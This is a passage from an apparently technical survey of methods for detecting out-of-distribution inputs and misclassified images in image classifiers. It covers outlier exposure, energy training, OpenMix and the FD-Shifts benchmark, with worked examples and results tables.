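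Hendrycks and colleagues also used the outlier loss instead of MSP as the confidence score, since the loss is high when a prediction is confident. This raised average AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5% on Tiny ImageNet, with smaller gains on the other sets.

### Training with energy margins

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, also turned it into a training loss. Let S be the energy score, with higher values for more familiar images. Their penalty uses an upper margin a and a lower margin b:

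energy penalty = average over familiar images of [max(0, a − S)²] + average over outliers of [max(0, S − b)²]

A familiar image adds to the penalty if its score is below a, and an outlier does so if its score is above b. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times the penalty. The margins tried were 15, 19, 23 and 27 for a, and 3, 5 and 7 for b, though the paper mistakenly swaps the two lists. An earlier version used a single margin for the gap between the two scores, but the scores themselves did not settle.

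The two methods can treat the same outlier very differently. Suppose b is 5.

| Logits of an outlier | OE loss | Energy score | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 4.34 | 8.00 | 9.0 |
| 3, −3, −4 | 4.34 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 1.10 | 9.10 | 16.8 |

The OE loss is the same for the first two rows because their probabilities are the same. The energy penalty is zero for the second row, where MSP is 99.7%, and largest for the third, where the classifier gives every class the same probability.

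With a CIFAR-10 classifier, energy training gave an average FPR95 of 3.3% across six outlier collections, compared with 8.5% for OE. The difference was largest on scenes, where energy training gave 9.0% and OE gave 19.1%. On CIFAR-100, energy training's average was 10.55 percentage points lower than OE's.

### What outlier training estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal classifier would learn from each of these losses, given unlimited data. The answer depends on two quantities:

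- r is the probability that an image came from the familiar set and not from the training outliers.
- q is the probability of the image's most likely class, assuming that the image is familiar.

The simplest way to estimate r is to train a discriminator, a program that only sorts familiar images from training outliers.

Energy training estimates r too. For a given image, the expected penalty is r(a − S)² + (1 − r)(S − b)² when S lies between the margins. This is smallest at

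S = b + r(a − b)

The ideal energy score therefore rises linearly from b to a as r goes from 0 to 1. It ranks images in the same order as r, so both scores have the same AUROC and FPR95.

OE gives a different result. Its outlier loss has the same average as the ordinary loss would have if every outlier carried a random class label. An ideal classifier reports how often each label goes with such an image, so its probability for class k is r times the probability of k for a familiar image, plus (1 − r)/n. Its MSP is

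MSP after OE = r · q + (1 − r)/n = 1/n + r(q − 1/n)

A third method adds a class for "none of these" and puts all the training outliers in it. The score can then be either 1 minus the probability of that class, which equals r, or the highest probability among the real classes, which equals r · q.

Three invented images show how the scores can disagree when there are three classes.

| Image | r | q | r · q | MSP after OE |
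|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a tractor | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| A hound that could be either breed | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| An unfamiliar machine shaped like a tractor | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The hound has the highest r, but OE ranks it below the unfamiliar machine. Doubt about the class lowers the OE score even when the image is plainly familiar. (The next section asks what OE does to misclassification detection.)

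Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme case in which a classifier must name the country that issued a one-euro coin, but half the photographs show the side that is the same for every country. For those photographs q is 1/n, so the OE score is 1/n whatever r is. If the training outliers are poker chips, an ideal OE classifier gives them a score of 1/n too. The OE score therefore cannot distinguish poker chips from the common side of a coin, although both r and r · q can.

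The authors then trained networks of the same design with each method. They took the training outliers from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, instead of 80 Million Tiny Images, because its creators had withdrawn that dataset over offensive content. The table gives average FPR95 in percent. The energy network trained with outliers for only ten extra rounds, while the others trained with them from the start.

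| Method | Ideal score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with MSP | – | 53.0 | 67.6 |
| OE | 1/n + r(q − 1/n) | 15.2 | 35.0 |
| Energy training | r | 18.6 | 35.9 |
| "None of these" class | r | 18.8 | 31.1 |
| "None of these" class | r · q | 16.5 | 33.3 |
| Classifier and discriminator in one network | r | 19.6 | 31.9 |
| Classifier and discriminator in one network | r · q | 16.0 | 33.0 |

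Every form of outlier training is far better than the ordinary classifier, but none is best on both data sets. Energy training loses its clear lead when the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found averages of 9.0% for energy and 8.3% for OE on CIFAR-10, and 33.0% and 34.9% on CIFAR-100. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues compared energy training with a classifier that was trained on outliers only in a short final stage. The OE classifier in the later comparison has the same error rate, 4.26%, as one that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers from scratch. That classifier detected outliers better than their fine-tuned version. The two comparisons also used different test outliers.

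The differences are larger on near-OOD images than in the averages. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, the version with a "none of these" class accepted 72.0% of outliers when the score was r, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary classifier. Using r · q reduced this to 55.2%. The discriminator had learned to recognise OpenImages photographs, and it apparently classed many CIFAR-100 images as closer to CIFAR-10. The classifier's uncertainty about the class then added information that r lacked. On house numbers, r did better than r · q, accepting 2.4% of outliers compared with 7.5%.

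Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend r · q as the safest choice when the situation is unknown. They also found that the two tasks help each other. When a CIFAR-100 classifier and a discriminator shared one network, combining their outputs by the OE formula gave an average FPR95 of 33.1%, compared with 41.9% when they were separate networks.

### Choosing the outliers

Real images worked better as training outliers than synthetic ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of familiar images as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. They also tested outliers from a generative network trained to produce images near the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10, these raised average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real images raised it to 97.2%.

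The variety of outlier images matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, respectively, so adding classes beyond 30 barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images made almost no difference.

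An outlier set can also fail if the engineer shrinks its images with a different resizing method from the familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that a discriminator can then reach 100% accuracy in training by detecting the resizing, but fail on new outliers.

Some later methods choose outliers by how hard they are for the current network. NTOM, from 2021, adds a "none of these" class and repeatedly searches a large pool for outliers of a chosen difficulty. A variant, ATOM, also alters the outliers slightly to make them harder. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the published code for both with 80 Million Tiny Images. The last row of the table gives results for their own "none of these" class with randomly drawn outliers, scored by r. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

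| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 8.3 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 79.8 |
| NTOM | 8.2 | 29.6 | 32.6 | 90.6 |
| ATOM | 7.8 | 27.8 | 34.6 | 89.8 |
| Random outliers, extra class | 7.5 | 24.8 | 34.8 | 81.6 |

Selecting hard outliers changed the averages by about two points at most and made the results worse on near-OOD images. NTOM and ATOM used a different network design, so the comparison is not exact. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier given hard outliers more weight in OE, which improved detection on the hardest test outliers but made it slightly worse on simple ones such as noise.

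In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested how few outliers are needed for training. They studied anomaly detection, in which the program has one set of normal images without class labels and must flag everything else. In their main tests, they treated one ImageNet or CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other classes as anomalies. A plain two-way classifier needed only 256 random outliers to beat the best earlier method on ImageNet, and a single well-chosen outlier was enough for an AUROC of 79.3%.

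A different loss worked better when there were fewer than 32 outliers or when the outliers were uninformative. It trains the network to map normal images close to one central point and outliers away from it, so the region that counts as normal stays compact even where no outliers mark its edge.

They also reached the best results at the time on both data sets without any training images, using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. They compared each picture with two captions: "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and "a photo of something".

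These results don't carry over directly to a classifier with many classes. Liznerski and colleagues found that the methods needed more outliers when the normal set combined many classes, which is closer to OOD detection. Random photographs from the web also helped little when the task was to distinguish textures or find defects in manufactured parts.

### When training outliers can stand in for later ones

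Outlier training relies on the training outliers resembling those the classifier will receive later. The resemblance matters because r compares how often the familiar set and the training outliers produce a given image. If neither would ever produce it, r is undefined, and the network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran two tests in which training on one kind of outlier did little or nothing to help detect others. In the first, a discriminator learned to separate CIFAR-10 from random noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on other outliers was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by outlier exposure (OE) with only house numbers as outliers. It accepted 0.03% of new house numbers but an average of 63.7% of other outliers. The ordinary classifier accepted an average of 66.4% of those other outliers, calculated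 from its published figures.

Outlier exposure (OE) worked much better with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers when the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. The classifier then accepted 26.1% of the CIFAR-100 images as familiar, compared with 54.1% when the training outliers came from OpenImages. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that CIFAR's creators drew its images from the tiny-image collection, so the training outliers from that collection have the same origin as the test outliers. Even so, OE hardly helped when the two CIFAR datasets were swapped. It accepted 79.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary classifier.

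Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested whether training on some outliers helps a network detect others. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and to put cups and skyscrapers in a third class for outliers. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure (OE) normally uses far more than two kinds of outlier, so the test exaggerates the problem.

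Training outliers don't always have to closely resemble the outliers to be detected, though. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with outliers from a collection of natural photographs, and its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. House numbers are a narrow category, so features that separate them from photographs probably separate them from most other things. When the familiar images cover scenes or 100 kinds of object, they are so varied that a new class may differ from them in ways the training outliers did not.

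### The cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues also measured how OE affects the classifier's own predictions. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with OE, using TIN-597 as the outlier set. OE improved detection on most of their new-class test sets but not on MNIST, whose digits look very different from natural photographs.

Outlier exposure (OE) also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, although earlier studies had found little or no such loss. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27% when they added OE at the end of training, but fell to 4.26% when they used it from the start. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers were 95.16% accurate without OE and 95.06% accurate with it. The loss therefore seems to depend on the outliers and the training recipe.

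OE did more harm under covariate shift, where the images look different but still belong to the trained classes. Li and colleagues tested it on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other collections with the same kinds of object, and on copies of CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog. OE reduced accuracy by over 10% across these sets. If a classifier has to keep working on images from a new camera or in bad weather, this loss could outweigh the better detection.

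Li and colleagues blame the training itself, which teaches the network to assign low confidence to a large and varied set of images. But lower confidence alone does not change an answer, because the same class can still come first, so OE must also have changed which class the network ranked highest. One possible reason is that STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain pictures from ImageNet, as does TIN-597, so the network may have learned to treat the look of ImageNet pictures as a sign of an outlier. That would not explain a loss on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with outliers from another source.

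## Using outliers to find misclassified inputs

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when an image fits none of them. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that OE makes errors on images from the known classes harder to detect, though this training might be expected to lower the classifier's confidence in those errors too. They then changed both the outliers and the loss, and the new version made errors easier to detect.

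### What outlier exposure does to errors

They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without OE, and used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score in every case. The outliers were 300,000 random photographs, none of them from a CIFAR class. The table gives misclassification detection results in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Familiar data | Network | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE | FPR95 without OE | FPR95 with OE |
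|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 90.13 | 90.02 | 43.33 | 46.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.14 | 93.09 | 30.15 | 38.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 93.14 | 91.44 | 38.64 | 45.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 84.91 | 83.81 | 65.65 | 71.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 88.50 | 86.36 | 56.64 | 62.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.20 | 84.25 | 62.79 | 70.39 |

On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, AUROC barely changes while FPR95 rises by almost nine points. FPR95 is more sensitive than AUROC to the least confident correct predictions, because they set its threshold. If OE lowers the confidence of even a small share of correct predictions, the threshold drops and more errors score above it.

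*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same four people, also reports the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which moved in the opposite direction. OE raised it slightly on all three CIFAR-10 networks, from 42.0% to 44.1% on the WideResNet. But this measure tends to rise when errors are more common, and OE had reduced that network's accuracy from 95.91% to 95.53%.

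### Why the errors become harder to find

The OpenMix paper offers two explanations. The simpler one is that OE lowers the classifier's confidence in its correct answers, which narrows the confidence gap between them and the errors. Plots of average confidence during training show a clear drop for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet.

The other explanation is that OE packs each class too tightly. Zhu and colleagues measured distances between images in the network's internal features and computed

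feature space uniformity = average distance within a class / average distance between class centres

A low value means compact, well-separated classes, and OE lowered it. Compact classes can help detect outliers, which may then land in the empty space between classes. But the network places a misclassified image among the images of the wrong class. If that class is very compact, the image ends up close to the correctly classified ones and gets a similar score.

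This evidence is only correlational, because the networks with tighter classes also had worse detection, but no experiment changed the tightness alone. The paper also argues that classes can be too loose for either task, so the ratio alone does not predict how well a new method will work.

The 2024 follow-up starts from the best possible decision rules. A detector should reject an image as a likely error if the image's most likely class is not likely enough, and as an outlier if the image is more typical of outliers than of familiar data. The first rule depends on q and the second on r, the quantities from the previous section, where the MSP of an ideal OE classifier was 1/n + r(q − 1/n).

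For a familiar image, the chance that the classifier is right depends only on q, but r varies among familiar images too. Suppose there are three classes. An oddly lit but unmistakable tractor has an r of 0.7 and a q of 1, so its MSP after OE is 80%. An ordinary photograph of a hound has an r of 1 and a q of 0.85, so its MSP is 85%. OE ranks the hound higher, although the classifier is more likely to be wrong about it. This effect can also help if a real network tends to misclassify the odd-looking images.

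### Scores for outliers applied to errors

The energy score, the maximum logit and ODIN also do worse than MSP at finding errors. They need no retraining, so each row below compares scores on one trained classifier. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Familiar data | Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 90.13 | 85.00 | 84.72 | 79.45 |
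| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.14 | 90.60 | 90.47 | 74.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 93.14 | 89.57 | 89.21 | 82.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 84.91 | 77.73 | 76.80 | 68.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 88.50 | 85.62 | 85.05 | 81.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.20 | 79.14 | 78.03 | 75.71 |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added ReAct, which caps large activations. It did worse than MSP on all six classifiers, by one point on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and by 18 points on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet.

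The earlier example of a hound that could be either of two breeds shows why. Evidence for a second class lowers MSP but raises the energy score, and classifiers often make errors by confusing two known classes.

The same pattern holds outside CIFAR. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) tested both tasks on one ImageNet ResNet-50. Replacing MSP with the energy score raised AUROC for detecting textures from 87.2% to 90.5% but lowered AUROC for detecting errors from 86.2% to 75.8%. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues classified actions in video clips. MSP beat the energy score and the maximum logit on three of their four data sets, and on the fourth the three scores differed by less than half a point.

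### How OpenMix blends images

The natural training material for an error detector is a set of misclassified images. A modern network often fits its training set almost perfectly, however, so few such images are left. OpenMix makes substitutes for them from outliers:

1. It adds a reject class to the classifier's original classes.
2. It pairs each familiar training image with a random outlier and blends the two, pixel by pixel, with a share λ from the familiar image and 1 − λ from the outlier.
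3. It labels the blend with the same shares, giving λ to the familiar image's class and 1 − λ to the reject class.
4. It trains the network on ordinary images and blends together. On CIFAR, the two losses have equal weight.
5. At test time, it takes both the answer and the MSP from the original classes only.

The share λ is random and usually falls between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose it is 0.6 for a photograph of a beagle and an outlier showing a mug. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the first image and 50 in the second, it has 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140 in the blend. The label is 60% beagle and 40% reject, so the loss is

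−0.6 · log(p_beagle) − 0.4 · log(p_reject)

| Prediction for the blend (beagle, foxhound, tractor, reject) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.86 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 97% | 2.78 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 |
| 60%, 0%, 0%, 40% | 0.67 |

The network thus learns to signal uncertainty by moving probability from "beagle" to "reject". OE would instead train it to raise the probabilities of "foxhound" and "tractor", even though the image contains no evidence for either.

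The result of the last step depends on whether the softmax still includes the reject class. If it does, the ideal prediction for this blend gives an MSP of 60%. If an engineer implementing the method deletes the reject logit before applying the softmax, the three remaining probabilities must add up to 100%, and "beagle" gets all of it. The formula in the OpenMix paper takes the largest softmax output among the original classes, which fits the version that includes the reject class.

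Zhu and colleagues argue that blends fill the sparse regions between and around the classes, where ordinary training places few examples. They support this with a proof for a simplified case in which a class forms a bell curve and the blends form two more, centred one standard deviation to either side. Adding the blends then increases the density of examples in the tails. The proof does not involve labels or confidence, so it cannot show that misclassified inputs will receive lower confidence scores.

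*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) had already blended familiar images with outliers, but its goal was to detect outliers closely related to the familiar classes, not misclassified inputs. Plain OE was slightly worse than MSP at detecting these outliers. Training on the blends improved detection and also raised accuracy.

### Better ranking and better accuracy

OpenMix improved AUROC for detecting errors by 0.4 to 2.0 points across all six combinations of network and data set. It also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points on all six, which benefits users but is not an improvement in detection.

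The table separates the two for the WideResNet. It converts the published percentages into counts per 10,000 test images, and "accepted" means that the error passes the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers. RegMixup is a method that trains on ordinary images and on blends of familiar images with one another, without outliers. (The CIFAR-100 count of errors for OE comes from its published AURC figures.)

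| Training | CIFAR-10 errors | Of these, accepted | CIFAR-100 errors | Of these, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 409 | 123 | 1,924 | 1,090 |
| OE | 447 | 173 | about 2,100 | about 1,320 |
| RegMixup | 290 | 109 | 1,750 | 988 |
| OpenMix | 284 | 63 | 1,737 | 955 |

On CIFAR-10, OpenMix leaves 60 fewer errors undetected than ordinary training. If it had missed the same share of its errors as ordinary training, it would have left 86 undetected, so its higher accuracy explains about three-fifths of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, higher accuracy explains about four-fifths.

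AURC, which is lower when ranking or accuracy is better, fell from 46.8 to 39.6 (multiplied by 1,000) on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet. The AURC of a perfect ranking also fell, from 19.8 to 16.0, which accounts for about half of the improvement. AUROC is unreliable for comparing classifiers that make different errors, as the next section explains.

RegMixup is a useful control because its accuracy is almost the same as OpenMix's, at 97.10% against 97.16% on CIFAR-10 and 82.50% against 82.63% on CIFAR-100. OpenMix ranks errors better on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 94.8% against 92.3%, but its advantage on CIFAR-100 is less than a point, at 89.1% against 88.3%. A variant that pastes a patch of one image into the other also raised AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet110, from 90.1% to 93.5%, even though it lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 93.7%.

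The gains in accuracy were largest on corrupted images. Over 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 88.3% and its AUROC for errors from 83.3% to 90.4%. Li and colleagues had found that OE cuts accuracy by over 10% on such images. They used a different network and different outliers, but the two methods evidently do not share this drop in accuracy.

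### The reject class and the blends apart

Zhu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. With only the reject class, the network trains on unblended outliers labelled "reject". With only blending, there is no reject class, and the outlier's share of the label is split evenly among the original classes. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, in percent.

| Familiar data | Network | Ordinary | Reject class only | Blends only | OpenMix |
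|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 90.13 | 91.15 | 87.13 | 92.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.14 | 93.95 | 90.71 | 94.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 93.14 | 93.07 | 87.76 | 93.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 84.91 | 85.53 | 82.51 | 85.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 88.50 | 88.08 | 86.24 | 89.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.20 | 86.78 | 84.09 | 87.45 |

The reject class alone raised AUROC on four of the six classifiers but lowered accuracy on all six, by up to two points. Blends alone lowered both AUROC and accuracy on all six. Their labels are spread evenly over the original classes, as in OE, so this result supports the view that the even spread causes the harm.

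The strength of the blending seems to matter mainly for accuracy. As the blends used with the CIFAR-10 ResNet110 went from nearly all one image to close to half and half, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 95.1%, while AUROC stayed between 91.9% and 92.5%. Even random noise gave a clear improvement when used as outliers, although photographs worked better.

### Errors and outliers together

The OpenMix paper presents the method as a unified detector for errors and unfamiliar images. To test that claim, the table lists FPR95, in percent, for the WideResNet. The outlier columns show averages over six collections, including textures, house numbers and scenes. LogitNorm is a training method that keeps the overall size of the logits fixed.

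| Method | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, outliers | CIFAR-100, errors | CIFAR-100, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 30.2 | 40.8 | 56.6 | 77.5 |
| Energy score | 39.1 | 25.5 | 64.2 | 74.9 |
| LogitNorm | 46.1 | 13.0 | 66.3 | 57.4 |
| OE | 38.8 | 3.5 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
| OpenMix | 22.1 | 16.9 | 55.0 | 68.9 |

OpenMix is the only method here that beats MSP in every column, but it is much worse than OE at detecting outliers. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, OE accepted 3% to 5% of outliers and OpenMix accepted 17% to 40%, five to eight times as many on each network. On ResNet110 and DenseNet, OpenMix also accepted more outliers than the energy score did with an ordinary classifier.

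Which method lets fewer bad inputs through depends on how common outliers are. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the published shares imply that OE lets fewer through once there are more than about 800 outliers per 10,000 familiar images. This estimate is rough because the 95% threshold is set on slightly different groups of images in the two tasks.

The OpenMix team later described the two tasks as apparently in conflict. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *RCL*, combined LogitNorm with a loss designed for error detection and found that outlier detection could improve while misclassification detection clearly got worse. *RCL* therefore trains the network first to separate right answers from wrong ones, and then to detect outliers under a constraint meant to preserve the first skill. *TrustLoRA* (2025) points out that a correctly classified image with an unusual appearance is also hard to tell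 from an image of a new class.

### Independent tests of OpenMix

The typicalness paper retrained OpenMix on CIFAR-100 and tested it with house numbers as the outliers. It also tested FMFP, the method that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues recommend. FMFP uses no outliers. It searches for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and averages the weights over the later part of training. In the last column, the detector must accept correctly classified images and reject both misclassified images and outliers. All figures are AUROC in percent.

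| Network | Training | Errors | Outliers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | Ordinary | 84.1 | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| ResNet110 | OpenMix | 85.3 | 69.3 | 80.3 |
| ResNet110 | FMFP | 87.2 | 75.0 | 84.9 |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 87.5 | 79.4 | 87.2 |
| WideResNet | OpenMix | 88.7 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| WideResNet | FMFP | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.9 |
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 85.8 | 79.8 | 87.6 |
| DenseNet | OpenMix | 87.3 | 78.3 | 86.8 |
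| DenseNet | FMFP | 87.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 |

OpenMix detected misclassified inputs better than ordinary training on all three networks. The results don't support the claim that it improves detection of both errors and outliers, because on two of the networks it did worse than ordinary training on outliers and on the combined test. House numbers are only one kind of outlier, but FMFP beat OpenMix in all nine comparisons and also classified more accurately.

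Outliers may still improve FMFP. When Zhu and colleagues combined the two methods on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the share of errors accepted fell from 25.2% with FMFP alone to 18.8%, and accuracy rose from 96.6% to 97.3%. AUROC rose by only 0.2 points.

Results on video were also mixed. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that OpenMix raised AUROC for detecting errors by 0.4 to 1.9 points on three of their four data sets, but lowered it from 89.3% to 87.5% on the fourth, HAC. The accuracies reported for HAC are consistent with a test set of 218 clips, of which the ordinary network misclassified about 39, so this drop could be due to chance.

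### Replacing the outlier images

Several later methods aim for the same benefit without a separate set of outliers. *SURE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines RegMixup and FMFP with a loss that lowers confidence on images the network often got wrong during training, and with a last layer that compares activation vectors only by direction. The table compares its WideResNet results with the published figures for OpenMix, in percent.

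| Familiar data | Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | FPR95 for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenMix | 97.16 | 94.81 | 22.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | SURE | 97.02 | 96.18 | 19.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenMix | 82.63 | 89.06 | 55.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | SURE | 83.71 | 90.33 | 54.34 |

SURE came out ahead even though its authors set aside a tenth of the training images for choosing settings. On CIFAR-10 it did so with slightly lower accuracy, so the better ranking is not a by-product of fewer errors. The recipe does not help every network. When they fine-tuned a large pre-trained transformer on CIFAR-10, SURE lowered AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4%. (*From Misclassifications to Outliers* extends SURE to unfamiliar inputs, as a later section describes.)

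*Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that OpenMix and FMFP require training a network from scratch, which takes a lot of computation on large data sets. Its method instead adapts a model already trained on images and text, using only a few labelled examples.

The 2026 video method keeps OpenMix's reject class and split labels but makes its outliers inside the network. One stream of the network processes a clip's frames, and another processes the motion between them. The method swaps 32 to 256 features between the streams, so the two no longer match. The reject class's share of the label is the number of features swapped divided by 256, so swapping 64 gives a label of 75% for the true class and 25% for "reject". A second loss penalises the network when its combined prediction is less confident than the prediction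 from either stream alone.

On the HMDB51 clips, swapping alone raised AUROC for detecting errors from 88.3% to 90.6%. Adding the second loss raised it to 92.0%, compared with 90.1% for OpenMix. When Liu, Dong and colleagues replaced the swapped features with random noise, AUROC was 90.8%, only half a point higher than with the second loss alone.

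## Testing whether detectors find a classifier's errors

Someone who relies on a classifier wants to know when an answer is wrong, whether the cause is a hard photograph, a new camera or a class the network never learned. Jaeger and colleagues call the task of detecting these errors failure detection. A failure detector should accept every input that the classifier labels correctly and reject every input that it labels wrongly, whether or not the input resembles the training data. In a 2023 ICLR paper, they argued that the usual comparisons of confidence scores do not measure how well a detector does this. They built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to measure it, and a simple softmax baseline performed best overall.

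### Three faults in common practice

Several research fields, including misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty research, develop confidence scores with the stated aim of catching a classifier's mistakes, but each uses its own tests and baselines. Uncertainty research often uses the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome. Because it requires probabilities, it cannot be used to evaluate an energy score or a distance to the training images. A method can therefore perform best in its own field without being compared with a simpler method from another.

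The tests also cover too few kinds of change. Misclassification papers mostly use ordinary test images, and OOD papers mostly add images of new classes. Blurred images, images from new cameras and images of unseen breeds fall between these, and the classifier gets only some of them right. A detector that works on ordinary images and new classes may still fail on them.

The third fault is grading a detector on how well it detects outliers when its stated purpose is to catch errors. The ape-and-bear classifier illustrates the difference.

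| Image | Classifier's answer | Graded against outliers | Graded against errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear of a familiar kind | "bear", right | accept | accept |
| Ape of a familiar kind | "bear", wrong | accept | reject |
| Meerkat | "ape", wrong | reject | reject |
| Ape of an unseen breed | "ape", right | reject | accept |

Suppose one detector ranks these images, from most to least trusted, as bear, unseen ape, mislabelled ape, meerkat. It has a perfect AUROC of 1 for errors but 0.75 for outliers. A second detector that swaps the middle two images gets 0.75 for errors and 1 for outliers, so which detector is better depends on whether they are tested on errors or outliers. A benchmark that counts unseen breeds as familiar avoids the conflict in the last row but not the conflict in the second row.

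The objection applies only when the goal is to catch errors. A biologist who wants the classifier to set aside possible new species really is looking for outliers, and the outlier label is then the right one. (Some benchmarks also put the wrong images in their outlier sets, as the next section describes.)

### How an extra mistake can raise AUROC

Misclassification papers evaluate detectors against the right label, but their usual measure can still mislead. The earlier list had ten predictions in order of confidence, with wrong answers at ranks 4 and 9. A second classifier might produce the same list but also get rank 10 wrong.

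| Wrong answers at ranks | Accuracy | Pairs in the right order | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 80% | 10 of 16 | 0.625 | 0.131 |
| 4, 9 and 10 | 70% | 17 of 21 | 0.810 | 0.141 |

The second classifier is worse, since it gives the same answers as the first on nine inputs and a wrong answer on the tenth. Yet its AUROC is 18 points higher, because AUROC can rise when a classifier makes mistakes that are easy to spot. The first classifier's right answer at rank 10 formed two pairs with the errors above it, both in the wrong order. Replacing that answer with an error removes those pairs and adds seven new ones with the remaining right answers, all in the right order.

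AURC moves the other way because it depends on the extra error itself as well as its position in the ranking. The increase is small because a threshold accepts the error at rank 10 only after accepting all the inputs ranked before it.

AUROC remains a fair comparison between post-hoc scores on one classifier, because every score is tested on the same errors. The errors can differ when a method changes the classifier, as outlier exposure, OpenMix and several of the methods in FD-Shifts do by retraining it. Jaeger and colleagues therefore ask for a single measure that applies to any confidence score and also reflects the score's effect on the classifier, and they chose AURC.

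### What FD-Shifts tested

The benchmark trains classifiers on six collections and tests each on ordinary images and on several kinds of shift.

| Training data | What the classifier sorts | Shifts in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | house numbers | images of objects |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | corruptions, new classes |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of object | corruptions, new classes, unseen members of a broader class |
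| iWildCam | animals in camera-trap photographs | new camera locations |
| BREEDS-Entity-13 | ImageNet images in 13 broad groups | unseen members of a group |
| CAMELYON-17 | tissue slides with or without a tumour | slides from another hospital |

For the CIFAR-100 test with unseen members, the classifier learns broad classes from some of their members and then has to recognise others.

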